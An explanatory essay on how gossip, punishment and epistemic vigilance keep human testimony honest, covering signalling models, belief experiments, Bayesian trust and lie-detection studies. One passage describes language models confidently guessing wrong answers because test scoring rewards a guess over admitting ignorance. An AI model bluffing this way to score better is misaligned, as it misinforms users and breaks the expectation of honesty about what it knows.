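# Gossip, punishment of liars and epistemic vigilance: how people keep testimony honest, and whether the same checks work on AI systems

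## Why does testimony need checks at all?

Philosophers use the word "testimony" more widely than lawyers do, for any claim that one party offers another to believe, in speech or in writing. Examples include a neighbour's remark that the bridge is closed, a textbook, a news report and the label on a medicine bottle. People depend on testimony for nearly everything they know beyond their own experience, including the date and place of their own birth. This dependence is risky because speakers make mistakes and sometimes gain by deceiving.

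Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have described several checks that reduce the risk of believing false testimony. Listeners judge whether a claim deserves belief, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, and they keep track of who first made it and how that person knew. They gossip, which in the technical sense means talking about absent people and judging them, and they shun or punish those who mislead. These are habits of people who live among one another. Since the early 2020s, people have also been getting answers from AI systems, and how far the same habits work on these systems is an open question.

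### What speakers want and what hearers want

Testimony needs checks mainly because speakers and hearers have different interests. Both put effort into a conversation, but the hearer wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants some effect on the hearer, such as a sale, a vote or a favour. The speaker does best with whatever message produces that effect, "regardless of whether it is true or false" (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, *Epistemic Vigilance*, 2010). Other people's ignorance is a smaller problem. The paper points out that others are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so if competence were the only worry, it might make sense to believe them blindly.

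Speakers often do best by telling the truth. Parents teaching their children have no reason to mislead them, and two people carrying a sofa downstairs have no reason to mislead each other. Even a selfish speaker has a mild reason to tell the truth when a lie would work no better, because the truth is easier to manage. But although people's interests overlap in most conversations, they rarely coincide exactly. The owner of a damp house, for example, will sell it faster by calling it dry.

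Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, had earlier set out the conflict as a table of gains and losses for a single telling:

| | The hearer trusts | The hearer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker is truthful** | Both gain | The speaker loses the effort; the hearer gains nothing |
| **The speaker is untruthful** | The speaker gains; the hearer loses | The speaker loses the effort; the hearer gains nothing |

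The two rows are identical for the speaker, because all that matters to her is whether the hearer believes her. The outcome for the hearer depends on both the row and whether he believes her. A hearer who believed everything would often be deceived, and more often still once speakers noticed, while one who believed nothing would be safe from deception but lose all the benefit of other people's knowledge. Hearers therefore have to adjust their trust to the speaker, the situation and the topic, and no method of doing so is foolproof.

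Sperber argues that communication lasts in a species only if senders and receivers both gain from it in the long run, so their interests must overlap but need not match. He was objecting to two older views. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animals signal mainly to manipulate one another, a view they later softened. Sperber concludes that some of the false beliefs people pick up from others arise when communication is working as it should, because one function of speech is to influence the hearer.

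### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

A hearer can end up with a false belief in several ways, which call for different remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A politician who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if there are none.

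A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. Under the traditional definition, Mary has not lied. Some philosophers, though, would count any statement made to deceive as a lie, and no definition is generally accepted.

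The distinction between lying and misleading is little comfort to John, and people generally seem to agree with him. In *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, 761 participants judged ten matched pairs of cases. In one pair, Dennis wants Rebecca to think that he is not going to a party, and he either says that he is not going or says only that he has to work. Participants generally judged the two kinds of deception morally on a par.

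Misleading is less risky for the speaker than lying because the speaker can deny the intention, a point Marsili (2025) stresses in *How online misinformation works*. A driver who suggests to a police officer that it might be best to take care of the ticket on the spot can later insist that he wasn't offering a bribe. Mary can likewise say that John drew his own conclusion. If people condemn misleading as severely as lying once they are sure the speaker intended it, then a misleading speaker's advantage comes from keeping them unsure.

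A speaker who makes an honest mistake believes what she says. Marsili notes that people penalize lies and honest mistakes differently. This makes practical sense, because a penalty can discourage lying but cannot give someone knowledge she lacks. But the two can be hard to tell apart. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin gives an example in *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication*, a 2015 essay on ICCI's website about cognition and culture. Someone says that a distant tree is full of juicy apples, and the fruit turns out to be poisonous manchineel. Before calling the speaker a liar, the hearer has to be able to tell the two kinds of tree apart himself, and has to rule out that the speaker could not.

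The psychologist Hugo Mercier replied that hearers don't need to work out why a speaker gave them bad information, because it is a reason to trust that speaker less whatever the cause. He added that much of the risk to hearers comes from negligent speakers, who pass on something half-heard without caring much whether it is true. Trusting these speakers less does some good, because they learn to take more care. Morin answered that shunning people who are merely ignorant often does hearers more harm than good, since the same person may know something valuable next time. Mercier seems right about carelessness and Morin about plain ignorance, but hearers who want to treat the two differently still have to find out which they are dealing with.

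### How cheap words can be honest

A falsehood can serve a speaker better than the truth and is just as easy to say, so it is puzzling that speech carries any information. Biologists met the same puzzle in animals. Their best-known answer is the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi put forward in the 1970s and which holds that signals are honest because they burden the animal that sends them. A peacock's tail takes a great deal of energy to grow and exposes the bird to predators, so only a healthy peacock can grow a large one and survive. This cannot explain honest speech, because saying "the bridge is safe" takes the same effort whether the bridge is safe or not.

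Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals need not harm the signaller. In their mathematical model, the signaller has some quality, such as strength, which the receiver cannot see, and chooses what level of it to advertise. In the simplest version, advertising any level up to the true one is harmless, and advertising a higher level is fatal. Every signaller therefore advertises the true level and suffers no harm, just as passengers who buy a ticket never pay the fine for travelling without one. The penalty for exaggerating need not be so severe. Lachmann and colleagues proved that if the harm increases smoothly with the level advertised, honest signallers can suffer as little of it as one likes, provided that it increases steeply enough beyond the true level.

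Later mathematical work has confirmed this. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general solution for a broad class of such models. In all of them, the cost of an honest signal does not affect whether honesty lasts, and honest signalling can even benefit the signaller directly. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise states that the potential cost of cheating maintains honesty. Számadó co-wrote all three papers, so they are one line of work rather than three independent ones, but the core result is a proof and does not depend on observations.

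Lachmann and colleagues use sparrows as a living example, while granting that biologists dispute the case. A male sparrow's black bib signals his fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can test the signal by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock's tail this way, because it signals the health of offspring that do not yet exist. She cannot catch a cheat in time to punish him, so the tail itself has to take a lot of resources to grow. The prediction is that animals will use signals that take few resources where the two sides want the same thing or the receiver can check, and signals that take more elsewhere.

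People who talk to each other are mostly in the sparrows' position. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, a dealer is selling a used car that gets 20 miles to the gallon. If he claims it gets 30, a buyer who finds out may sue him, hit him or damage his reputation. Nobody will punish him for claiming 10, though that is just as false. The penalty rises only for falsehoods that help the dealer and hurt the buyer.

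Penalties from hearers also suit language in a way that penalties built into the words could not. Suppose a man asks a relative for food in a language that combines number words with food words. If saying "two" carried a penalty large enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, the penalty would be too large for anyone who wanted two apples. Hearers respond to what a whole sentence meant, so they can punish a false sentence without penalizing the use of its words elsewhere. But they punish what they think the speaker said, so where misunderstandings are common, honest speakers get punished too.

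The step from birds to people is the weakest part of the argument. Lachmann and colleagues called it a sketch. They gave no formal model in which punishment keeps the meanings of words stable, and they did not explain why hearers would bother to punish anyone.

### When a lie pays

The idea fits into a short inequality. Let *G* be what a speaker gains from a lie, over and above what the truth would have brought. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers it, and *L* what the speaker loses in that event. A lie does not pay when

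*p* × *L* > *G*

The left side is the expected loss, meaning the average loss per lie if the speaker told many lies of the same kind.

A lie that gains the liar 10 and is discovered one time in five can be worth telling if only the victim reacts. If the victim refuses to deal with the liar again, and the liar loses 20 as a result, the expected loss is one fifth of 20, or 4, so the liar still gains 6 on average. If the victim also warns four others, and the liar loses another 20 from each of them withdrawing, the total loss on discovery is 100. The expected loss is then 20, which is more than the lie gains, even though the liar is no more likely to be caught. Two others would have been enough, since three withdrawals make the expected loss 12.

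Lying also stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery rises above one half, even if the victim is still the only one to withdraw. A fine of 40 on top of the victim's withdrawal would have the same effect at the original one-in-five chance of discovery. Vigilance and source tracking raise *p*, the chance of discovery, while gossip and punishment raise *L*, the liar's loss if discovered. Because the two multiply, raising one does little if the other is near zero, as when a severe penalty applies to lies that nobody can detect.

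Speakers can also change the terms of the inequality. Deniability and hedging both reduce *L*, although Marsili observes that hedged claims also persuade less, while a speaker who says "certainly" gains more if believed and loses more if wrong. Lachmann and colleagues expect cheap talk to fail in three situations, each corresponding to a term in the inequality. In one-time dealings, *L* is small because the victim has no future business to withdraw. When nobody can verify the claim, *p* is close to zero. The third situation is when a lie brings in more than any sanction the community is likely to impose.

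The example makes two assumptions that favor the checks. The first is that a victim who discovers a lie breaks with the liar, which Sperber doubts is usual. People keep believing spouses, colleagues and politicians they have caught lying. They have some reason to, because a lie in one situation is poor evidence of lying in another, and because each speaker knows things that nobody else can tell them. So the real *L* may be well below the figure for a complete break. The second assumption is that the four others believe the warning. But a warning is itself testimony and can be false, which is why Morin suspects that explaining honest speech by reputation is circular.

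### Speakers with unclear stakes

A language model is an AI system that writes answers to what users ask. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how its provider, the company that trains it, does so in two stages. The model first learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text, and the provider then refines it, often to reduce false answers. Plausible falsehoods survive both stages. In May 2025 a leading open model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper puts part of the blame on the tests developers use to judge models. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. People take such tests too, but they learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, where bluffing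 has consequences. A model's guess is hardly a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a belief and an intention to deceive, but it misinforms the hearer just as much. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's model-based service, over 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that the three most common topics were practical guidance, the search for information and writing. OpenAI has since announced more than a billion active users (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). A person who bluffed on that scale would soon lose friends, customers and credit. A language model has none of these to lose, and it is unclear what could stand in for *L* in its case. Its provider can lose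 money and reputation, but it does not choose the individual answers and may never learn which of them were false.

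## How do hearers decide whom and what to believe?

The threat of a penalty deters some lies, but hearers still have to judge what they are told. The fullest account of how they do this is the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010. They propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms, some for assessing the speaker and others for assessing the claim. They assembled the theory from existing work in several fields and describe a number of its assumptions as rather speculative, so each part needs to be tested separately.

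### Understanding a claim without accepting it

A speaker normally wants hearers to understand her and to believe or do something as a result, but she can succeed at one and fail at the other. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara has asked Joan to bring a bottle of champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought that Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He already believes that she has some money, so Barbara's reply would be pointless if she meant only that. He therefore takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He reaches this interpretation by looking for a meaning that would be worth his attention if it were true, and he may still think that Barbara is wrong.

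Donald Davidson held instead that we should interpret other people's words in whatever way agrees most with what we already believe. Andy would then settle for the trivial reading, and a hearer who always did this would seldom discover that he was mistaken. Sperber and colleagues think that interpretation requires more trust than this, and that the hearer must be ready to change his own beliefs to fit what he hears. This trust is tentative, because he can interpret a sentence as if he were going to accept it and still reject it.

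On this theory, an utterance sets off both interpretation and assessment, and the two run side by side. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly. A person has to be vigilant already to notice that something seems wrong, which is a problem for the alternative view that people trust by default and become vigilant only after noticing.

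Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, argues that the two processes are even more entangled, because doubts about a speaker can change what we take her to mean. She borrows an example from Sperber (1994). Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter usually leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for her to stay until one, and doesn't know that John has found out. At half past eleven Carol is bored and says, "It's late." If John assumes she is being honest, he'll look for another meaning, such as that it is late for the last train. He will realize that she means the babysitter only if he suspects a trick. The example relies on intuition, not experiment, but it is hard to see how John could understand Carol correctly without first doubting her.

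### Judging the speaker

A reliable speaker has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this particular hearer. Joan, for example, may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints, but not when she is selling one. People often adjust their trust to the topic and occasion, but this takes effort, and they also fall back on a general impression of how trustworthy someone is.

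People judge very quickly whether someone seems trustworthy. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Ratings of trustworthiness after the brief view correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for attractiveness was 0.69, even though attractiveness is visible in a face. The experiment did not test whether the impressions were correct. Many social psychologists would doubt that they were, since they think behaviour depends more on the situation than on character. Sperber and colleagues reply that general impressions need not be baseless. Some people find that being reliable with everyone benefits them in the long run, and others can identify them by their past actions. Watching for nervousness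 or shifty eyes helps much less, because people are poor at detecting lies from how a speaker behaves.

Studies of children help separate the abilities involved, which appear at different ages. In an experiment that Mazzarella describes, 16-month-old infants looked at pictures of familiar objects and heard a voice name them. They tended to be surprised by a wrong name from a person looking at the picture, and by a right name from a person with her back to it. Neither surprised them when the voice came from a loudspeaker. Infants therefore seem to expect accuracy from people in a position to know before they can say much themselves. By the age of two, children often try to correct statements they think are false, and by three they prefer informants who have been accurate before. In one set of experiments, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over a series of false judgments from people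 working for the experimenters.

Children take longer to learn to deal with dishonesty. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. But children did not understand until four that what a speaker said was false when the experimenters had described that speaker as a liar. At around four, they also began to recognize a lie when they had heard only that the speaker meant to deceive them, and this ability improved until about six. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that vigilance towards deception has three components, which develop separately.

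The results make sense given how much thinking each task requires. A three-year-old can prefer a kind speaker for the same reason she prefers a kind playmate, without understanding how an unkind speaker might mislead her. To make use of the label "liar", she has to infer something about the world from a fact about the speaker. To recognize an intention to deceive, she has to keep in mind that the speaker believes one thing and wants her to believe another.

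The change at four comes at about the age when children pass the standard false-belief test, in which they have to predict, for instance, that someone will look for a toy where he left it and not where it has since been moved. Psychologists could once have explained the change as the discovery that beliefs can be false, but this became less plausible when later experiments that do not rely on language suggested that children expect people to act on false beliefs by their second year. Sperber and colleagues offer two other explanations. Four-year-olds may have better control of their attention and impulses, which would help with both tasks. Or worrying about being misled may lead children to start paying attention to what other people wrongly believe. The evidence they review does not settle the matter.

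### Judging the claim

Hearers can judge a few claims without knowing anything about the speaker. Someone who says "I am mute" aloud is wrong, and a sound proof remains sound even if a dishonest person presents it. Hearers have to compare most claims with what they already believe, but they cannot search their whole memory every time someone speaks.

Sperber and colleagues argue that Andy doesn't need to, because understanding a sentence already brings a few relevant beliefs to mind. To work out what Barbara meant, he had to think about the price of champagne and about Joan's income. One of those beliefs conflicts with Barbara's claim, and he notices this with almost no extra effort. This shortcut is imperfect, because a hearer can accept a claim that contradicts something he knows if nothing in the conversation reminded him of it.

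When a claim conflicts with what we believe, our response depends on how far we trust the speaker and how sure we are of our own belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, we ignore him. If Gil looks about 22 but tells us he is 29, we correct our guess, because he knows his own age and we were judging only from his face.

The difficult case is a trusted speaker who contradicts a firm belief. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is only 22. Hardly anyone can qualify as a doctor by that age, so you now have to trust Lucy less or be less sure that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. If one option is clearly easier, they may take it without being aware of the other. Otherwise, they have to stop and think about which beliefs to keep.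 We rarely face this choice with perception. Someone who thought that Joan was in the garden and then hears her voice in the living room updates the belief, because there is no speaker to doubt.

### Do people believe first and doubt later?

According to a rival view, hearers cannot understand a claim without believing it, at least for a moment. Its supporters trace it to the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza and contrast it with René Descartes's view that people can consider an idea neutrally before accepting or rejecting it. If Spinoza was right, vigilance can only correct beliefs that hearers have already formed.

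The psychologist Daniel Gilbert based an experiment on the disagreement. He compared the mind to a library whose staff label every novel but leave factual books unlabelled. If they are interrupted before labelling a new novel, it will look like a factual book. Similarly, if disbelief is an extra step, interrupting people should make them mistake false claims for true ones, but not true claims for false ones.

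Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this on 35 students at the University of Texas. The students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly definitions of words in Hopi, a Native American language. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. A few seconds after most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, the students classified statements as true, false, seen but not marked true or false, or never seen.

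| Statement | Interrupted by the tone? | Remembered as true | Remembered as false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False | No | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False | Yes | 33% | 35% | 32% |

The interruption left memory for true statements almost unchanged, but correct answers about false ones fell from 55% to 35%. The students were not just guessing "true" when unsure, because when they mistook a new statement for one they had seen, they more often called it false. But the bottom row shows that interrupted students remembered false statements as false about as often as they remembered them as true, which does not look like automatic belief. The data are also limited, since each student saw only two false statements with an interruption.

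Gilbert and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and were told whether each smile was sincere or faked. A distracting task cut correct identification of the fakes from 65% to 35%. Whether the women were told before or after seeing a smile that it was fake made no difference. In the other, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They were more likely to judge a false statement about glarks true if they had speed-read it a few moments earlier. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert and two co-authors, reported that such errors affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended longer prison terms when the false statements made the crime seem worse than when they made it seem milder.

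These results persuaded some philosophers. Mandelbaum (2014) concludes that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false, much as they get angry at a rock after stubbing a toe on it.

Sperber and colleagues object that Gilbert's Hopi statements gave people no reason to be vigilant, because nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. Learning that Patrick is not a good father, however, may have many implications. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would be informative, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

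*On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes another experiment by Hasson's team, which tested more directly whether people can stay neutral. Participants saw a face together with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best." The experimenters marked some statements as true and some as false, and left others unmarked. A word then appeared for a quarter of a second, and participants pressed a button to show whether it was an English word. People recognize a word faster when they already have a related idea in mind. If understanding a statement meant believing it, participants should have recognized "optimist" as quickly after an unmarked statement as after one marked true, but they were slower after the unmarked one. The simpler reading is that they had not yet made up their minds about the unmarked statements, though a defender of Spinoza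 could answer that the word "true" strengthened an existing belief.

Prior knowledge also affects what people believe. Peters reports that Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) reran Gilbert's experiment with statements about which people already had firm beliefs, such as "Soft soap is edible." Distraction no longer led them to accept the false ones. In a second study, Richter's team briefly showed people short sentences one word at a time and asked only whether the last word was spelled correctly. People were slower and made more mistakes when the right answer was "yes" but the sentence was false, or when the answer was "no" but the sentence was true. They had evidently judged whether the sentences were true, even though nobody had asked them to and they had almost no time to do so.

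The most telling result, though the least fully reported, comes from a conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), which repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook more false ones for true than true ones for false, as Gilbert had found. When they were implausible, the pattern reversed. If people first believed every statement regardless of its content, this reversal should not happen. We would expect it if people who no longer remember whether a statement was true judge it by how likely it sounds.

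Peters also objects that Gilbert's participants were all distracted or in a hurry, so the experiments cannot show what happens when people are neither. People may stay neutral about a claim unless distraction or hurry leads them to accept it.

On balance the evidence favours Sperber and colleagues, who allow that people are mildly biased towards accepting what they are told but deny that they believe it automatically. Gilbert's work still identifies a weakness, in that distracted people retain false claims, especially on subjects they know nothing about, where they most need other people's testimony.

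### Putting numbers on trust

If hearers weigh both the speaker and the claim, how much should each count? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides an answer. The evidence here is the fact that the speaker made the claim:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance she would say it if true ÷ chance she would say it if false)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car is reliable, which is odds of 3 to 7. He asks an honest mechanic, who gets such questions right nine times in ten, and she says it is reliable. She is nine times as likely to say so if the car is reliable as if it isn't, so the odds become 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. A dealer who calls every car reliable is equally likely to say so either way, so after hearing him the buyer stays at 30%.

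Hearers often do not know which kind of speaker they are facing. Suppose the buyer thinks the speaker is equally likely to resemble the mechanic or the dealer. The chance that she would call the car reliable is 95% if it is (the average of 90% and 100%) and 55% if it isn't (the average of 10% and 100%). If she calls it reliable, the buyer's estimate of the chance that it is rises only to about 43%.

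That is well below 55%, the midpoint between 79% and 30%, because the claim also makes the buyer trust the speaker less. Given his doubts about the car, he would expect an honest mechanic to call it reliable only about a third of the time, while a dealer always would. Hearing the claim therefore lowers his estimate of the chance that she is honest from 50% to about 25%. If he had started out 90% sure that the car was reliable, that estimate would have fallen only to 45%. So an unlikely claim damages trust in the speaker more than a likely one does, which is Lucy's problem when she says that Gil is 22.

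Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, extend this reasoning to speakers with mixed motives. In their model, a speaker giving advice chooses her words according to how the hearer's resulting action will pay off, and she values each action at

λ × the hearer's gain + (1 − λ) × her own gain

The number λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence. At 1 she cares only about the hearer, and at 0 only about herself. The hearer asks what combination of motives and facts would have led her to give her advice, and adjusts his beliefs accordingly.

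The model predicts that hearers will trust advice less when the speaker profits from it, even if her profit has nothing to do with whether the advice is good. A wet window is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once we notice that the sprinkler is on. Likewise, a large commission is enough to explain a recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the product is good. Benevolence should weaken the effect, because a speaker who cares about the hearer would not recommend something bad to earn a commission.

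Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 77 American adults, who imagined that someone had recommended a credit card to them. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants thought less of the card as the bonus rose, but the more benevolent they considered the adviser, the smaller the drop. When the adviser was a stranger, some ratings fell below neutral, as if the recommendation counted against the card.

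A larger study with a similar design, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added advice about houses and medicines. Its first experiment, with 626 participants, produced the same pattern. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, fitted the answers slightly better than the Bayesian model did. To distinguish between the two, the second experiment, with 555 participants, used incentives that benefited adviser and hearer together, for instance by splitting the bonus equally. Trust rose with the size of the incentive, which the Bayesian model predicts but the subtraction rule does not.

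People therefore seem to consider whether the speaker's interests conflict with their own, not just whether she has any. This supports the idea that they adjust trust to the situation, but they might do so by switching between simple rules rather than by anything like the model's calculation. The researchers also excluded 83 people who had not understood that the gains were shared, and participants judged imaginary offers with the incentives spelled out, whereas a real adviser may not mention her commission.

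### Persuading someone who doesn't trust you

On these figures, a speaker who would say the same thing whatever the facts cannot change anyone's mind by asserting it, but she can still give reasons. Sperber and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so outright, so she mentions instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may already have noticed the visits, and if not, he will probably take her word for them. Once he thinks about them, he can see for himself why Steve might have a girlfriend there.

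Barbara has used Andy's vigilance to her own advantage. He checks claims against the beliefs he has in mind, so she reminds him of a belief that supports her claim. He can then accept her conclusion without trusting her judgment about Steve's love life, as long as he accepts the premise and sees that it would be odd to then reject the conclusion.

Mercier and Sperber have argued that people reason mainly to find arguments that will convince others and to evaluate the arguments that others give them. On their account, it makes sense that people who reason show a strong confirmation bias, looking for evidence on their own side and neglecting the rest, as a lawyer does when preparing a case. This bias is harder to explain on the usual view, which is that reasoning helps individuals correct their intuitions and reach better conclusions alone.

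Other psychologists attribute the bias to limited mental capacity or a lack of motivation. Sperber and colleagues answer that attempts to remedy these problems make little difference, and that the bias seems to affect reasoning but not intuitive judgment. They also point out that the bias can be useful when people who disagree want to find the right answer. Each person can collect the arguments for one side and let the others look for flaws, which is less work than having everyone consider every side. When everyone agrees from the start, nobody looks for flaws, and the group may come to hold a more extreme version of its original view.

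Argument reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. Andy still depends on Barbara for premises he cannot check, and she chooses which ones to mention. She could mislead him by leaving out that Steve's mother lives in New York. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In their Bayesian model, the hearer interprets such statements in light of the speaker's likely agenda.

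## How are lies found out, and how do people trace a claim to its source?

Andy may never learn that Barbara left out Steve's mother. If he does, it will probably be weeks later, when a friend mentions where she lives. Lies also tend to come out later, through other people, although most people believe they can spot a liar by watching and listening.

### Watching the speaker

Psychologists test this belief by recording people who tell truths and lies, usually in equal numbers, and asking others to say which is which. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 recordings of about a minute. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned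 towards believing what they heard. Of 292 groups who had to choose between "lie" and "truth", the best scored 73% and the worst 31%, and the results of larger experiments were mostly close to the average.

Bond and DePaulo point out that this ability to tell lies from truths is real, and that the effect is larger than most that social psychologists study. But it is of little use to a hearer. Judges call 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so the impression that someone is lying multiplies the odds of a lie by only 47/39, or about 1.2. If one statement in ten were a lie, only about 12% of the statements judged to be lies would actually be lies.

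One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, cites a survey across 75 countries in which 64% of people said that liars avert their gaze. When DePaulo and colleagues pooled the research on such cues in 2003, they found that eye contact was unrelated to lying. A higher voice and wider pupils may be real signs, but very weak ones. Graham compares them to height as a sign of sex. Men are taller than women on average, but knowing that one of two people is taller doesn't tell you that the taller one is a man, and the cues to lying are weaker still.

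Students who lie on an experimenter's instructions have little to fear, so they may show fewer signs of lying than real liars do. To address this objection, the communication researcher Timothy Levine and two colleagues had 126 students play a quiz for cash, each with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. When the person running the quiz left to take an emergency call, the partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder and suggested looking. Thirty students cheated, and 18 of them later denied it on camera.

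Another 127 students watched a selection of the recordings. They correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the false ones. They correctly judged 95% of the true confessions, but only 12% of the false confessions that innocent students had recorded at Levine's request. The judges were evidently relying on the fact that people rarely confess to things they haven't done, not on how the speaker looked.

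Some people seem sincere and others seem shifty, whether or not they are telling the truth. The fraudster Bernie Madoff fooled professional investors partly because he seemed so trustworthy. People are only a few percentage points better than chance at detecting lies. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* attributes that small advantage to a few people who lie so badly that they usually give themselves away.

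Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that people may detect lies without being aware of it. They argue that people have a reason not to accuse someone of lying immediately, because a false accusation can damage the accuser's reputation. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, finds the evidence unconvincing, partly because it compares outcomes that are not comparable.

People detect lies much better when they know something about the situation. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite eight experiments in which such knowledge raised accuracy from 57% to 75%. In another experiment, people who could only see the speaker were right 51% of the time. People who knew what the speaker stood to gain were right 76% of the time if they also saw the speaker and 97% of the time if they didn't, so watching the speaker made them less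 accurate.

### How lies come to light

Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 American students in 2002 to recall a lie someone had told them and to describe how they had found out. Eight could not think of one. Graham gives the most common answers:

| How the student found out | Share |
|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
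| A confession | 14% |
| The speaker's behaviour | 2% |

A student might hear that a friend who had claimed to be ill was at the county fair, or find cigarette ends in the car of someone who had supposedly given up smoking. Most of the lies came out at least an hour after they were told, and many took weeks or months. Only three came out immediately because of how the speaker behaved.

Park and colleagues warned against putting much weight on the exact percentages, since neither the students nor the lies were a random sample. People also can't recall lies they never discovered, and they may forget minor ones. Asking how they found out about a lie encourages them to name the proof and leave out what first made them suspicious, such as an odd look.

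Sánchez and colleagues relied less on memory by having 25 Spanish students fill in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie. The students reported 67 lies over ten weeks. In 61% of cases they had suspected nothing beforehand, and 83% of the clues that exposed these lies were something other than the speaker's behaviour. Students who did become suspicious often watched the speaker, but 14 of the 19 strategies they rated most useful involved other information. The biggest difference from Park's results is that 43% of the lies came out within ten minutes, perhaps because the surveys caught small lies that people soon forget.

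Another study found a larger role for behaviour. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Both sets of answers were mostly about behaviour. Students who described a single lie listed an average of 3.1 behavioural cues and 1.8 pieces of other information. But someone might list several signs of nervousness, while a single photograph can be enough to expose a lie. When we count students instead of cues, the gap is smaller, with 81% mentioning behaviour and 73% mentioning other information. An earlier analysis that pooled four studies found that 82% of the clues were not behavioural. Behaviour probably makes people suspicious more often than Park's figures suggest, but it seldom proves that someone lied.

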